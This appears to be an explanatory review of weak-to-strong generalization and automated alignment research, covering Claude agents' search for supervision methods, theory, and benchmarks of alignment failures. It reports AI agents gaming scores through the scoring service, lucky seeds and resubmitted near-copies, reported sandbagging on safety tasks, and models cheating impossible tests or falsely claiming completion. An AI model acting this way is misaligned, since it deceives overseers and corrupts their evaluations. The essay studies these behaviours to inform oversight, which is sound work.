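Normally, researchers compare versions of a method on a validation set and use a separate test set once, at the end. The agents got a test score after every submission. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so 0.97 is the best score from a search guided by those same scores.

A rough calculation indicates how much harmless trial and error could add to the best score. Suppose the test set has 2,000 pairs, with the teacher at 60% and the ceiling at 75%. Chance would typically shift an accuracy near 70% by about one point, or 0.07 in PGR. If the agents submitted 100 equally good methods whose scores varied independently, the best would score about 2.6 points above its true accuracy, or 0.17 in PGR. The real effect should be smaller for the same number of submissions, because methods tested on the same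 pairs tend to get the same ones right and wrong. This can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily explain the difference between 0.8 and 0.97.

Deliberately using the scores could add more. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.

Wen and colleagues worried that the agents would overfit by piling up tricks, so they tracked the length of the code and had Claude rate its complexity. Both measures rose at first and then leveled off while PGR kept climbing. This is some evidence against overfitting through piled-up tricks, but these measures wouldn't detect overfitting from selecting a lucky seed, which adds no complexity.

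The ceiling may also have been easier to reach than it sounds. The 0.93 method averages 16 models and evaluates every pair in both orders, which would probably improve a model trained on correct labels too. Wen and colleagues define the ceiling only as the strong student's performance when trained on correct labels. If that student was a single model without the averaging, some of the measured recovery came from averaging rather than from weak supervision.

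The shifted part of the test could have a similar effect. A ceiling model learns the preferences in HelpSteer's labels, and Le and colleagues found that such training carries over imperfectly to other preference datasets. If a student relies more on its general judgment, its score might drop less on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. It could then catch up with the ceiling model without learning HelpSteer's preferences equally well.

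### Transfer to mathematics and code

Developers would use these methods where correct labels don't exist, so they couldn't tune against PGR. Performance on tasks the agents hadn't used in their search is a better guide to the methods' value. Wen and colleagues applied two methods the agents had found on chat preferences to judging solutions to math and programming problems. They allowed themselves to adjust each method's settings but not to add or remove parts.

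The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result is about double that of the best human-tuned method. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

The second method relies heavily on the strong model's judgments before finetuning, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. A developer might anticipate this by testing the strong model on a few problems with known answers. Without such problems, the developer can't tell from the method alone that it has stopped helping.

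This transfer test is the strongest evidence in the study that the agents found something general, because a lucky fit to one set of chat comparisons wouldn't carry over to mathematics. Two results on code, one moderate and one negative, are too few to show how often such methods transfer. If the researchers used PGR to adjust the settings, even these figures depend on correct labels that a developer wouldn't have.

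In all three tasks, the model also picks one of two options, and the methods depend on this. Swapping the order requires exactly two answers, and the noise model needs only two error rates because each question has only one wrong answer. None of the methods described would apply directly to writing a proof or a program.

They could contribute indirectly, by training a judge that then rewards a model for its answers. But the study measured accuracy on fixed sets of answers, as OpenAI's did. No one has tested whether a judge trained this way would stay accurate while another model is trained to score well with it. The web agents that learned to satisfy an 8B judge without completing their tasks are a reason for caution.

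### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved accuracy on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

They used the noise-modeling method. Anthropic's announcement calls it the agents' "most effective" method, but the technical account lists its score as 0.78, well behind the leaders. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported in its headline that the results then vanished in production. That slightly overstates the finding, since nobody had tried the 0.97 method in production.

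Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the strong model's initial preferences. When they asked the base model to choose between two answers with a single letter, it hardly favored either, so applying Bayes' rule barely changes the teacher's estimate. In the earlier example, the estimate for A would be 28% without the strong model. A strong model that gave A 70% raised it to 47%, but one that gives A only 52% raises it to 29%. The student then trains on a slightly softened copy of the teacher's labels.

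The authors suspect that they failed to bring out what the model knew. They had tried only the single-letter question, and letting the model reason before choosing might have produced clearer preferences. This explanation is plausible and easy to test. It also means that the method requires finding a good way to question the strong model on each new kind of data, which is much of the original problem.

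The result resembles what OpenAI found on ChatGPT preferences, where the confidence loss also failed. Both methods let the student correct its teacher, so both need a student whose own predictions are useful on the task. Small public models judging public datasets may meet that condition more often. Wen and colleagues also note that methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models but might work on larger ones, so agents searching on small models could overlook them.

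### Scores raised by other means

Some agents raised their scores without making progress on weak supervision. They exploited the scoring service and patterns in the data that happened to correlate with the correct labels. The authors had not predicted these tactics, and when they changed the setup to block one, the agents found others.

Limiting submissions stopped the tactics only when the limits were very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and kept using the tactics.

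The mathematics and code tasks were the most vulnerable to shortcuts, even though the researchers had worked to remove giveaways, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. They therefore ran the main search on chat preferences and kept the other two tasks for testing transfer. On mathematics and code, the agents' shortcuts worked equally well under distribution shift, because the shifted test data contained the same patterns.

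Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, so they don't invalidate the results. This answers the objection for the tactics the researchers recognized. It helps that the methods were still easy to read. The researchers report that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if developers train research agents only on outcomes, and suggest also training agents to keep their work understandable.

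*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* treats the study as an early example of automation in which agents improve a metric and people judge whether the improvement is real and how far it extends. Those judgments took considerable work in this case. The researchers could interpret the score of 0.97 only after reading the code, excluding some entries, and trying two methods on new tasks and a third on a production model.

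They mainly recommended letting agents search on several datasets at once and then testing the results on new ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), which studied a different set of problems and kept a benchmark hidden from the agents. They found that improving scores on a single benchmark did not produce results that generalized.

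Arcadia Impact, a research group that runs its own teams of Claude agents, has seen similar behavior on unrelated tasks. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes one run in which the scores rose steadily and the researcher in charge thought it had gone well. A closer look at the logs showed that one agent had decided the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-copies of the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In the group's most successful run, the metric reached its maximum almost immediately, so the agents made up harder tests of their own and used those to improve their methods.

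## Why recovery differs from task to task

| Experiment | What the student produces | Source of the weak signal | True outcomes in the student's training | Graded against | Recovery (PGR unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, text classification | A yes-or-no answer | Small model's labels | No | Correct labels | Above 0.2 naive, nearly 0.8 with the confidence loss |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | One move | Small model's moves | No | Best move | Near 0 to above 0.4 |
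| Burns and colleagues, ChatGPT preferences | A choice between two answers | Small reward model | No | Human choices | About 0.1 |
| Le and colleagues | A choice between two answers | Small reward model | No | Preference labels | About 0.5 on the same dataset |
| Wen and colleagues | A choice between two answers | 0.5B model's labels | Not as labels, but test scores guided the search | Preference labels | 0.23 tuned by people, 0.97 by agents |
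| Tao and Li | A chat answer | 125M model's choices | No | Reward model and GPT-4 | No PGR; level with human labels |
| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* | A chat answer | 3B model's answers | No | GPT-4 | No PGR, for lack of a ceiling |
| Yang, Ma and Liu, grade-school problems | A worked solution | 2B model's solutions | No | Final answer | 0.08 naive, about 0.75 filtered |
| Yuan and colleagues | A long reasoning trace | 1.5B model's traces | Only when an answer key selects the traces | Final answer | 0.58 without the key, 0.94 with it |
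| Plesner and colleagues | A short program | 4B model's verdicts | No | Unit tests | No PGR; at its peak, about half the gain from real tests |
| Ye, Wang and colleagues | A sequence of actions | 7B agent's attempts | Yes, as the simulation's scores | Simulation's scores | 0.88 to 1.08 |

Recoveries near or above 1 come from experiments that used true outcomes to select the training data or guide the search for a method. In mathematics, a prompt with four example solutions had already brought the student two thirds of the way to the ceiling. These results are therefore limited evidence of how much a student can learn from weak labels alone.

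The contrast between text classification and ChatGPT preferences is the hardest to explain, because the same team used the same family of models and the student picks one of two options in both tasks. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since Burns and colleagues trained for two passes through the data on classification and one on preferences. They also used the weak labels to decide when to stop training, but only for classification. That stopping rule raised PGR by roughly 5 points, so it can explain only a small part of the difference.

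### Noisy labels and a small gap

People disagree about which chat answer is better, so even a good reward model matches their choices only about 70% of the time. That leaves a gap of only a few points between teacher and ceiling. The small gap explains why gains on preferences are small in absolute terms and why PGR is so unstable on some datasets, but not why OpenAI's students recovered only a tenth of the gap.

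Suppose that raters pick the worse answer with probability ε, at random. A model that identifies the better answer with probability *a* then matches the raters' choices with probability

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a$$

Noise shrinks every difference in accuracy by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. This factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of PGR, so it cancels. With ε = 0.25, measured accuracies of 62%, 62.8% and 70% for the teacher, student and ceiling correspond to true accuracies of 74%, 75.6% and 90%. The true gap between teacher and ceiling is 16 points rather than the measured 8, but PGR is 0.1 either way.

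Results on public preference data also count against this explanation. The average gap in Le and colleagues' experiments was only 2.2 points, yet naive students recovered about half of it. Their students were five to eight times the size of their teachers, a much smaller difference than in most of OpenAI's pairs. However, OpenAI's recovery was poor even when student and teacher were close in size.

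Disagreement between raters is also partly systematic, because each dataset has its own conventions, such as how much its raters valued length or caution. A ceiling model can learn these from the true labels, but a student can't recall them from pretraining, and a weak teacher passes on only those it has learned. Elicitation therefore won't close this part of the gap, and the student has to be taught the conventions. SEAM relies on general principles, and its poor results are consistent with this explanation.

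### How clearly the model represents the concept

Another possible explanation is that pretrained models represent the concept of a preferred answer less clearly than they represent sentiment. Burns and colleagues thought that a concept might be easier to elicit if it is salient to the model. As an example of a concept becoming salient without labels, they cite Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), whose model learned to represent sentiment clearly just by predicting the text of online reviews. Reviewers usually make it plain whether they liked the product, so tracking sentiment helps predict their words. By contrast, ordinary text rarely contains two replies to the same request along with a rater's choice between them.

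The best evidence for this idea is that training on the conversations, without the rankings, raised PGR on preferences by 10 to 20 points, even against a higher ceiling. Some of that gain may have come from good answers in the data. The starting model may also matter. OpenAI's students had only been pretrained, whereas Le and colleagues' Llama models had already had chat training, which should make the quality of a reply more salient. Wen and colleagues used a student without chat training and got a PGR of at most 0.23 from known methods. These studies differ in too many other ways to show whether chat training explains the gap.

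Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how weak-to-strong generalization develops during pretraining. They froze 154 saved versions of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B, from throughout pretraining, and trained a linear classifier on each version's features using labels from a 1B model. The tasks were to choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two answers.

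Students built on the earliest pretraining checkpoints did worse than their teachers. With later checkpoints, accuracy rose above the teacher's and then leveled off. For Pythia, students did worse with about the first 15 checkpoints, which cover less than 3% of pretraining because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints most often at the start. Any finished model is far beyond that point, so a lack of pretraining can't explain OpenAI's poor result on preferences.

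A student's accuracy closely followed that of a linear probe trained with correct labels on the same frozen model's features. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy (R² ≈ 0.90) and predicted it better than the model's pretraining loss did. This strong correlation is not very surprising, because the student was also a linear classifier on those features, and features that suit a classifier trained on correct labels will usually suit one trained on weak labels too.

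Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why pretraining should matter. In their model, learning a task means turning a direction in a high-dimensional space toward a target direction. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to the target. For sufficiently hard tasks, and with data proportional to the number of dimensions, training then makes almost no progress even on correct labels. Pretraining helps by finding the direction along which the data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the target, training on weak labels moves the student closer still, until its expected squared distance from the target approaches a limit of at most

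$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

The first term comes from random noise in training and shrinks with the step size δ. *G* measures the size of that noise. In the second term, φ measures the teacher's bias and μ measures how strongly training pulls toward the target. Halving the teacher's bias cuts the second term to a quarter of its size.

"Close enough" means within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees in the calculated cases, although simulations succeeded from about 50 degrees away. The bound also doesn't compare the student with its teacher, so it can't guarantee that the student does better. In longer simulations, the student's error fell below the teacher's, leveled off, and then slowly rose back toward it. The student in this model can fit the weak labels perfectly by copying the teacher, so enough training should eventually make it do that.

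Pretraining a language model involves much more than finding one direction, and according to the paper, other theoretical work obtains weak-to-strong gains without pretraining. The paper's experiments also cover only preferences, so they don't show that preferences are less salient than sentiment or entailment. Showing that would require measuring probe accuracy on many tasks before weak training and checking whether it predicts recovery. Without an independent measure of salience, the explanation risks becoming circular, because a concept would count as salient if students recovered it.

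### Errors that are easy to copy

Recovery also depends on which labels are wrong. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the accuracy of the weak labels fixed but varied which questions had the errors: the longest, the shortest, the hardest or easiest for the strong model, or a random set. Recovery varied enormously. Students learned to reproduce the errors on the longest questions very quickly, while with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

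Two observations suggest that copying the supervisor's errors isn't the main reason for poor recovery on preferences, although weak reward models may make errors that students can easily copy, such as favoring longer answers. First, stopping training at the best possible moment added only about 5 points of PGR on preferences, compared with 15 on classification, though the single pass through the preference data also left less time to overfit. Second, larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller students did, as on the other tasks, but they didn't recover a clearly larger share of the gap on preferences, so many of their disagreements must have been new mistakes.

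*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, under certain conditions, every departure from the teacher is an improvement. The theorem concerns tasks where the answer is a number, such as an essay score, and measures error as the average squared difference:

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement between student and teacher}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

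An example shows where the gain comes from. Suppose an essay and a reworded copy both deserve 0.7, but the teacher scores them 0.9 and 0.3. The student's features are the same for both, so it must give them the same score, and 0.6 fits the teacher's labels best. The teacher's mean squared error is (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.10, the student's is 0.01, and the mean squared difference between their scores is 0.09. A student that could score the two essays separately would copy 0.9 and 0.3, so its error would be the same as the teacher's.

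The theorem makes three further assumptions:

- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. This holds if training changes only a final linear layer.
- The correct function is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's labels.

For a convex set, the lines from that closest function to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The inequality then follows from Pythagoras's theorem. A second version of the result allows the last two assumptions to hold only approximately, but it adds error terms.

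In tests on synthetic data, molecular properties and essay scores, the gain was usually close to the disagreement. The extra terms can be large, though. On one molecule dataset, subtracting the disagreement from the teacher's error gave −0.89, while the student's actual error was 1.39. When the better model taught the worse one in the synthetic tests, disagreement matched the accuracy that the student *lost*, so a developer can't tell from disagreement alone whether the student improved or got worse.

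The theorem doesn't hold when error is measured by counting wrong answers. If a teacher gets 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong and the student disagrees with it on 12, the student could get anywhere from 18 to 42 wrong. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification by measuring error with cross-entropy, which compares probabilities. The extension still requires either a convex set or a student that combines *k* models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as *k* grows. It doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, because a model can improve its probabilities without choosing correctly more often.

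### Correction by neighboring examples

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies classification directly. Its analysis uses neighboring examples, such as a text and its paraphrases. If a mislabeled example has many correctly labeled neighbors, and the student usually gives neighbors the same label, then copying the mistake would make it mislabel the neighbors too, so it can fit the labels better overall by ignoring the mistake.

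Their theorem applies separately to the examples with each true label. Let α be the teacher's error rate on them, which must be below one half. Let *d* be how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and *u* the share of examples on which the student is inconsistent with any neighbor. The number *c* measures how well correct labels reach the mislabeled examples. If the student is consistently right on a large enough share *s* of the correctly labeled examples, their neighbors must include more than a share *cs* of the mislabeled ones. If *d* and *u* are also small enough, then

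$$\text{student's error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,u$$

Suppose the teacher is wrong 20% of the time, the student disagrees with it 20% of the time, and *u* is 1%. If *c* is 0.9, the student's error is at most about 14%, so the student must be more accurate than the teacher, but if *c* is 0.3, the limit rises to about 32% and improvement is no longer guaranteed.

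Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if it appeared less often, and left the review unlabeled if the two appeared equally often. The student was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained text model.

| True label | Estimated *c* | Teacher's error | Upper limit from theory | Student's error, worst of five runs |
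|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The limits come from a tighter version of the theorem, which correctly indicated that the student would improve on negative reviews and might not on positive ones. The student also did much better than chance on reviews the rule had left unlabeled. The features matter as much as the labels, because a student that only counted words could have reproduced the rule exactly and learned nothing more. The estimates of *c* are approximate, and this is a single dataset with an unusually simple teacher.

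The theory could explain why some preference errors persist, such as a bias toward long answers. Paraphrasing both answers in a pair rarely changes which one is longer, so a teacher with this bias will probably mislabel these neighboring pairs too, leaving few correct labels close enough to help the student correct the error.

Lang and colleagues suggest choosing the student that best fits the weak labels while staying as consistent as possible between neighboring inputs. Burns and colleagues had already tried something similar on some of their classification datasets. They had the student rephrase each question and penalized it for answering the two versions differently, but this didn't help.

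### Long answers and sequences of actions

The confidence loss and several of the Claude agents' methods need a short list of possible answers, which a worked solution doesn't provide. Burns and colleagues thought that one variant, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer, might adapt to generated text, but it did worse than the main confidence loss on classification. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a program can extract each solution's final answer, which can then be compared like a label. The form of the output can't explain the poor recovery on ChatGPT preferences, where there are only two options and the confidence loss still failed.

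Long outputs also break the assumptions behind the theorems. Lang and colleagues assume a fixed set of labels and a teacher that is right more than half the time on each label. But a problem can have many correct solutions that look quite different, and the 2B teacher solved only a quarter of the grade-school problems. Similar wording is also a poor guide to correctness. Changing one digit can make a solution wrong, and a student that treats the two nearly identical versions alike will miss the error.

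The squared-error theorem assumes a convex set, an assumption that doesn't hold when a whole network is finetuned. This may not matter much, since the predicted gain still appeared in synthetic tests with three kinds of non-convex set. A bigger problem is that a small average error doesn't ensure a usable result. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 2% of its steps will finish a 20-step task only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), assuming the mistakes are independent.

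Both theorems also evaluate the teacher and student on the same distribution of inputs, but an agent that acts differently from its teacher will reach situations the teacher never labeled. If the teacher only judges finished attempts, Lang and colleagues' theorem could apply to a fixed collection of those attempts, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the collection.

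## Whether the evidence carries over to open-ended research

Nobody can reliably grade open-ended research, so the case for using weak supervision there rests on results from other tasks. The plan is for people to rate research as well as they can and for developers to train a strong model on those ratings with weak-to-strong methods. That model then judges the work of an automated researcher during its training. For the researcher to deserve trust, four things must be true:

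1. The strong model already has good research judgment, and the ratings only need to bring it out.
2. Training on the ratings doesn't teach the model the raters' mistakes.
3. The trained judge stays accurate while another model learns to score well with it.
4. The automated researcher works as honestly where nobody can check the result as where somebody can.

### Judgment the model may already have

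A large model has read many papers, reviews and failed replications, so it may well have learned to tell a sound experiment from a flawed one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, showed that researchers can draw a lot of judgment out of a pretrained model without outside labels. The model labels a dataset itself, and the method searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that avoid contradictions, such as rating both A above B and B above A. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a model trained on these labels scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for one trained on correct labels.

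Another experiment used a task that people do badly, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five annotators got about 60% right. The model scored 79.7% with its own labels and 80.5% with correct ones, so elicitation can bring out abilities that the overseers lack.

The main objection is that models have read text resembling most of the tasks tested so far, which Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Superhuman research judgment would have to develop in some other way, such as through reinforcement learning, and might be harder to elicit. The blog result partly addresses this worry, because the model can't have learned the skill from human guesses that are right 60% of the time. But bloggers often mention whether they are men or women, so ordinary text contains plenty of correct answers. It contains none about whether a proposed technique would keep a superhuman system safe,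 because nobody knows yet.

The right concept also has to stand out from the others the model has learned. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a set of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess this preference, and their method did no better than chance. Human ratings would help here by showing what the raters wanted.

Even when a model has the intended concept, a method can elicit a more salient one instead. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether political statements were factually correct. The elicitation methods needed either no labels or only labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. Nearly all the methods gave answers that tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy.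 On arithmetic problems, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, picked at random.

The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as about arithmetic. That would be a serious fault in a judge of research. Canavan and colleagues give fuzzy conceptual research questions as an example of what a model may not know enough to answer. They didn't test weak-to-strong training, which uses labels for the actual task. Those labels could steer a model toward the facts and away from politics if they correlate more with the facts than with politics.

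In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike suggests that a model that had only learned to recognize good ideas as well as human researchers do could read everything on the internet and find the ones they had missed. Recognizing a good idea can be easier than coming up with it. Leike says he probably wouldn't have come up with weak-to-strong generalization, but he and his colleagues quickly saw it was worth pursuing once Collin Burns proposed it. The model wouldn't find ideas that researchers would wrongly reject on sight, and Leike hoped to add scalable oversight for those.

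### Learning the raters instead of the research

Human raters' mistakes may be easier for a future model to copy than small models' mistakes are for today's student models. Burns and colleagues call this risk imitation saliency.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of research proposals. They choose the proposal with more merit in 70 pairs and the more impressively written one in 85. A student model that can judge both merit and polish matches more of the ratings by judging polish, even though the raters choose the proposal with more merit well above chance. A student that can predict the raters perfectly matches all 100 ratings. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help, because judging polish or predicting the raters still fits them better than judging merit.

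Researchers also share mistakes. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute give the example of the ether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A judge trained on physicists' ratings from 1880 would probably have favored proposals that assumed the ether existed. Physicists abandoned it after the 1887 Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment research can rely on this kind of correction, because the event that exposes a mistake could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

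There is little direct evidence about human supervisors. In the blog experiment, Wen, Ankner and colleagues put human labels for 48 pairs into the prompt, and the model did much worse than with its own labels. But only 53.8% of the human labels were right, so the model may have done worse because it learned almost nothing from them, not because it learned to copy them. On Alpaca, a set of comparisons between chat answers, accuracy was 65.5% after training on individual people's labels and 68.0% after training on the model's own. The correct answer was the majority choice of four raters, so this test can detect harm from one person's mistakes but not from mistakes that most raters share.

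One reply is that people judge work better than they produce it, so their ratings may be good enough. Leike reports an estimate that raters for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, were two to three orders of magnitude better at evaluating answers than at writing them, measured in pretraining compute. That estimate was for everyday requests, and the margin could be much smaller for research. Ratings that are better on average may also not help in the worst cases. When Yang, Shen and colleagues gave students a second, conflicting objective, many of the new errors occurred in cases the supervisor didn't know.

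### Training a model against the judge

In 2023, Burns et al. and Leike left open whether a weak-to-strong reward model would stay accurate while another model was trained to score well on it. Later experiments have had mixed results.

The most encouraging result comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues. They labeled 5,000 comparisons without human help and used them to train a reward model, starting from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They then used the reward model to train a chat assistant over 250,000 attempts, and trained a second assistant with a reward model built on production-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code.

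However, another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants. If it shared errors with the reward model used in training, answers that exploited those errors would have scored well. The strong model also generated the labels from its own judgments, without a weak supervisor, although Wen, Ankner and colleagues consider this setup a special case of weak-to-strong generalization.

A weaker judge can train a stronger model when answers are easy to check. In *RLSR* (2025), GPT-4o solved 42% of the integration problems and rewarded a 7B model that initially solved 50%. The 7B model reached 67% and was still improving when training stopped. Anyone can check an integral by differentiating it, so a judge may recognize a correct solution it couldn't have found. Research proposals rarely have such a check. Even on the integration problems, the model being trained could exploit small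 judges unless their prompts were carefully written.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to how well it will work when a model is trained against it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which judges that reason before scoring consistently did better than simpler judges on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once developers trained a model against them. A reward model with a high PGR could have the same problem.

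Developers can retrain the judge as the model's answers change. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this, using a reference reward model as the ground truth. Each round of retraining left the model less able to exploit the judge, but the improvement leveled off after three rounds and some exploitation remained. A weak supervisor would be in a worse position than the reference model because it would have to label increasingly good answers with the same limited judgment.

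### Behavior where nobody can check

Leike's "leap of faith" happens when developers rely on a model for work they can't evaluate, and the model may detect that they can't. No experiment can fully reproduce this situation, because the experimenters need a way to check what the model did. But they can look for models that behave differently across kinds of task.

One reason for concern is OpenAI's disclosure, cited by frmsaul (2026) in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, that it had caught GPT-6 Astra sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on safety research tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which the coding task was impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of cases that it had finished. The testers could recognize a false report because they knew the task had no solution, but an overseer usually doesn't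 know whether an open research question has an answer within reach.

Leike proposes many overlapping consistency checks. A model's answer to a large problem should agree with its answers to the parts. It should give matching answers when asked the same thing in different words, in sessions that share no information, and its probabilities should add up. A lying model would have to pass every check, so each new one makes lying successfully harder, ideally too hard for even the best models. These checks can't catch a model that is honestly and consistently wrong.

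Such a model would be enough to make the plan fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without deliberate sabotage, automated research could produce a convincing but false case that a system is safe.

### Ten alignment failures with benchmarks

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how well agents can do alignment work when the results can be scored. They chose ten kinds of misbehavior and, for each one, a small public chat model with plenty of room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and submitted the code to a monitor, which was another copy of Opus 4.8. Approved methods had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the chat model. The rules barred the agents from using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's behavior.

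Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that training had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

This measure resembles PGR, but uses a perfect score in place of the strong ceiling. The agents' target was the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps would score 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. The table shows Chen and colleagues' results for the best methods.

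| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
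| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the methods that topped the leaderboards also improved results on a benchmark hidden from the agents. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehavior in nearly all the audits by Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge model grades the responses.

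For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best favors lucky attempts. Thirty runs in which agents started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs without one.

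In a smaller trial that reversed the usual difference in ability, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. This suggests, encouragingly, that one generation of models could help align the next, but the audit score guided the search, so it was no longer an independent test.

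These results provide little evidence about open-ended research, because people had already made most of the open-ended decisions. They chose failures that the field had studied widely, and they inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark. If nobody has noticed a failure, there is no benchmark on which an agent can try to improve the score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a retitled version of the paper, makes the narrower claim in its title and cautions that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

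Even in this study, some judgments couldn't be made from a score alone. Methods had to preserve the model's general abilities, but the check only caught drops larger than about 11 to 13 points on a test of following instructions. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Whether drops of that size are acceptable depends on what the model is for.

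The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Models that plan research and predict results

Other studies train research judgment more directly. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a student, a 30B Qwen3 model, to write research plans. Another model read published papers and turned each into a research goal and a list of requirements that a good plan should meet. The student saw only the goal, and a frozen copy of the student from before training graded its plans against the list. The reward was the share of requirements met, with a penalty for plans longer than 750 words.

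Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10 after training. They thought the trained model's plans were sounder and more likely to succeed, but found them clearer to carry out in only 44% of comparisons and more feasible in 36%.

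This experiment also gives evidence on whether a grader stays reliable when a model is trained to raise its scores. The grader's scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger grader, Claude 4 Sonnet. Later plans had more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. Goel and colleagues relied on the stronger grader to choose the version from step 100, and they point out that the developer of a frontier model would have to use human experts instead.

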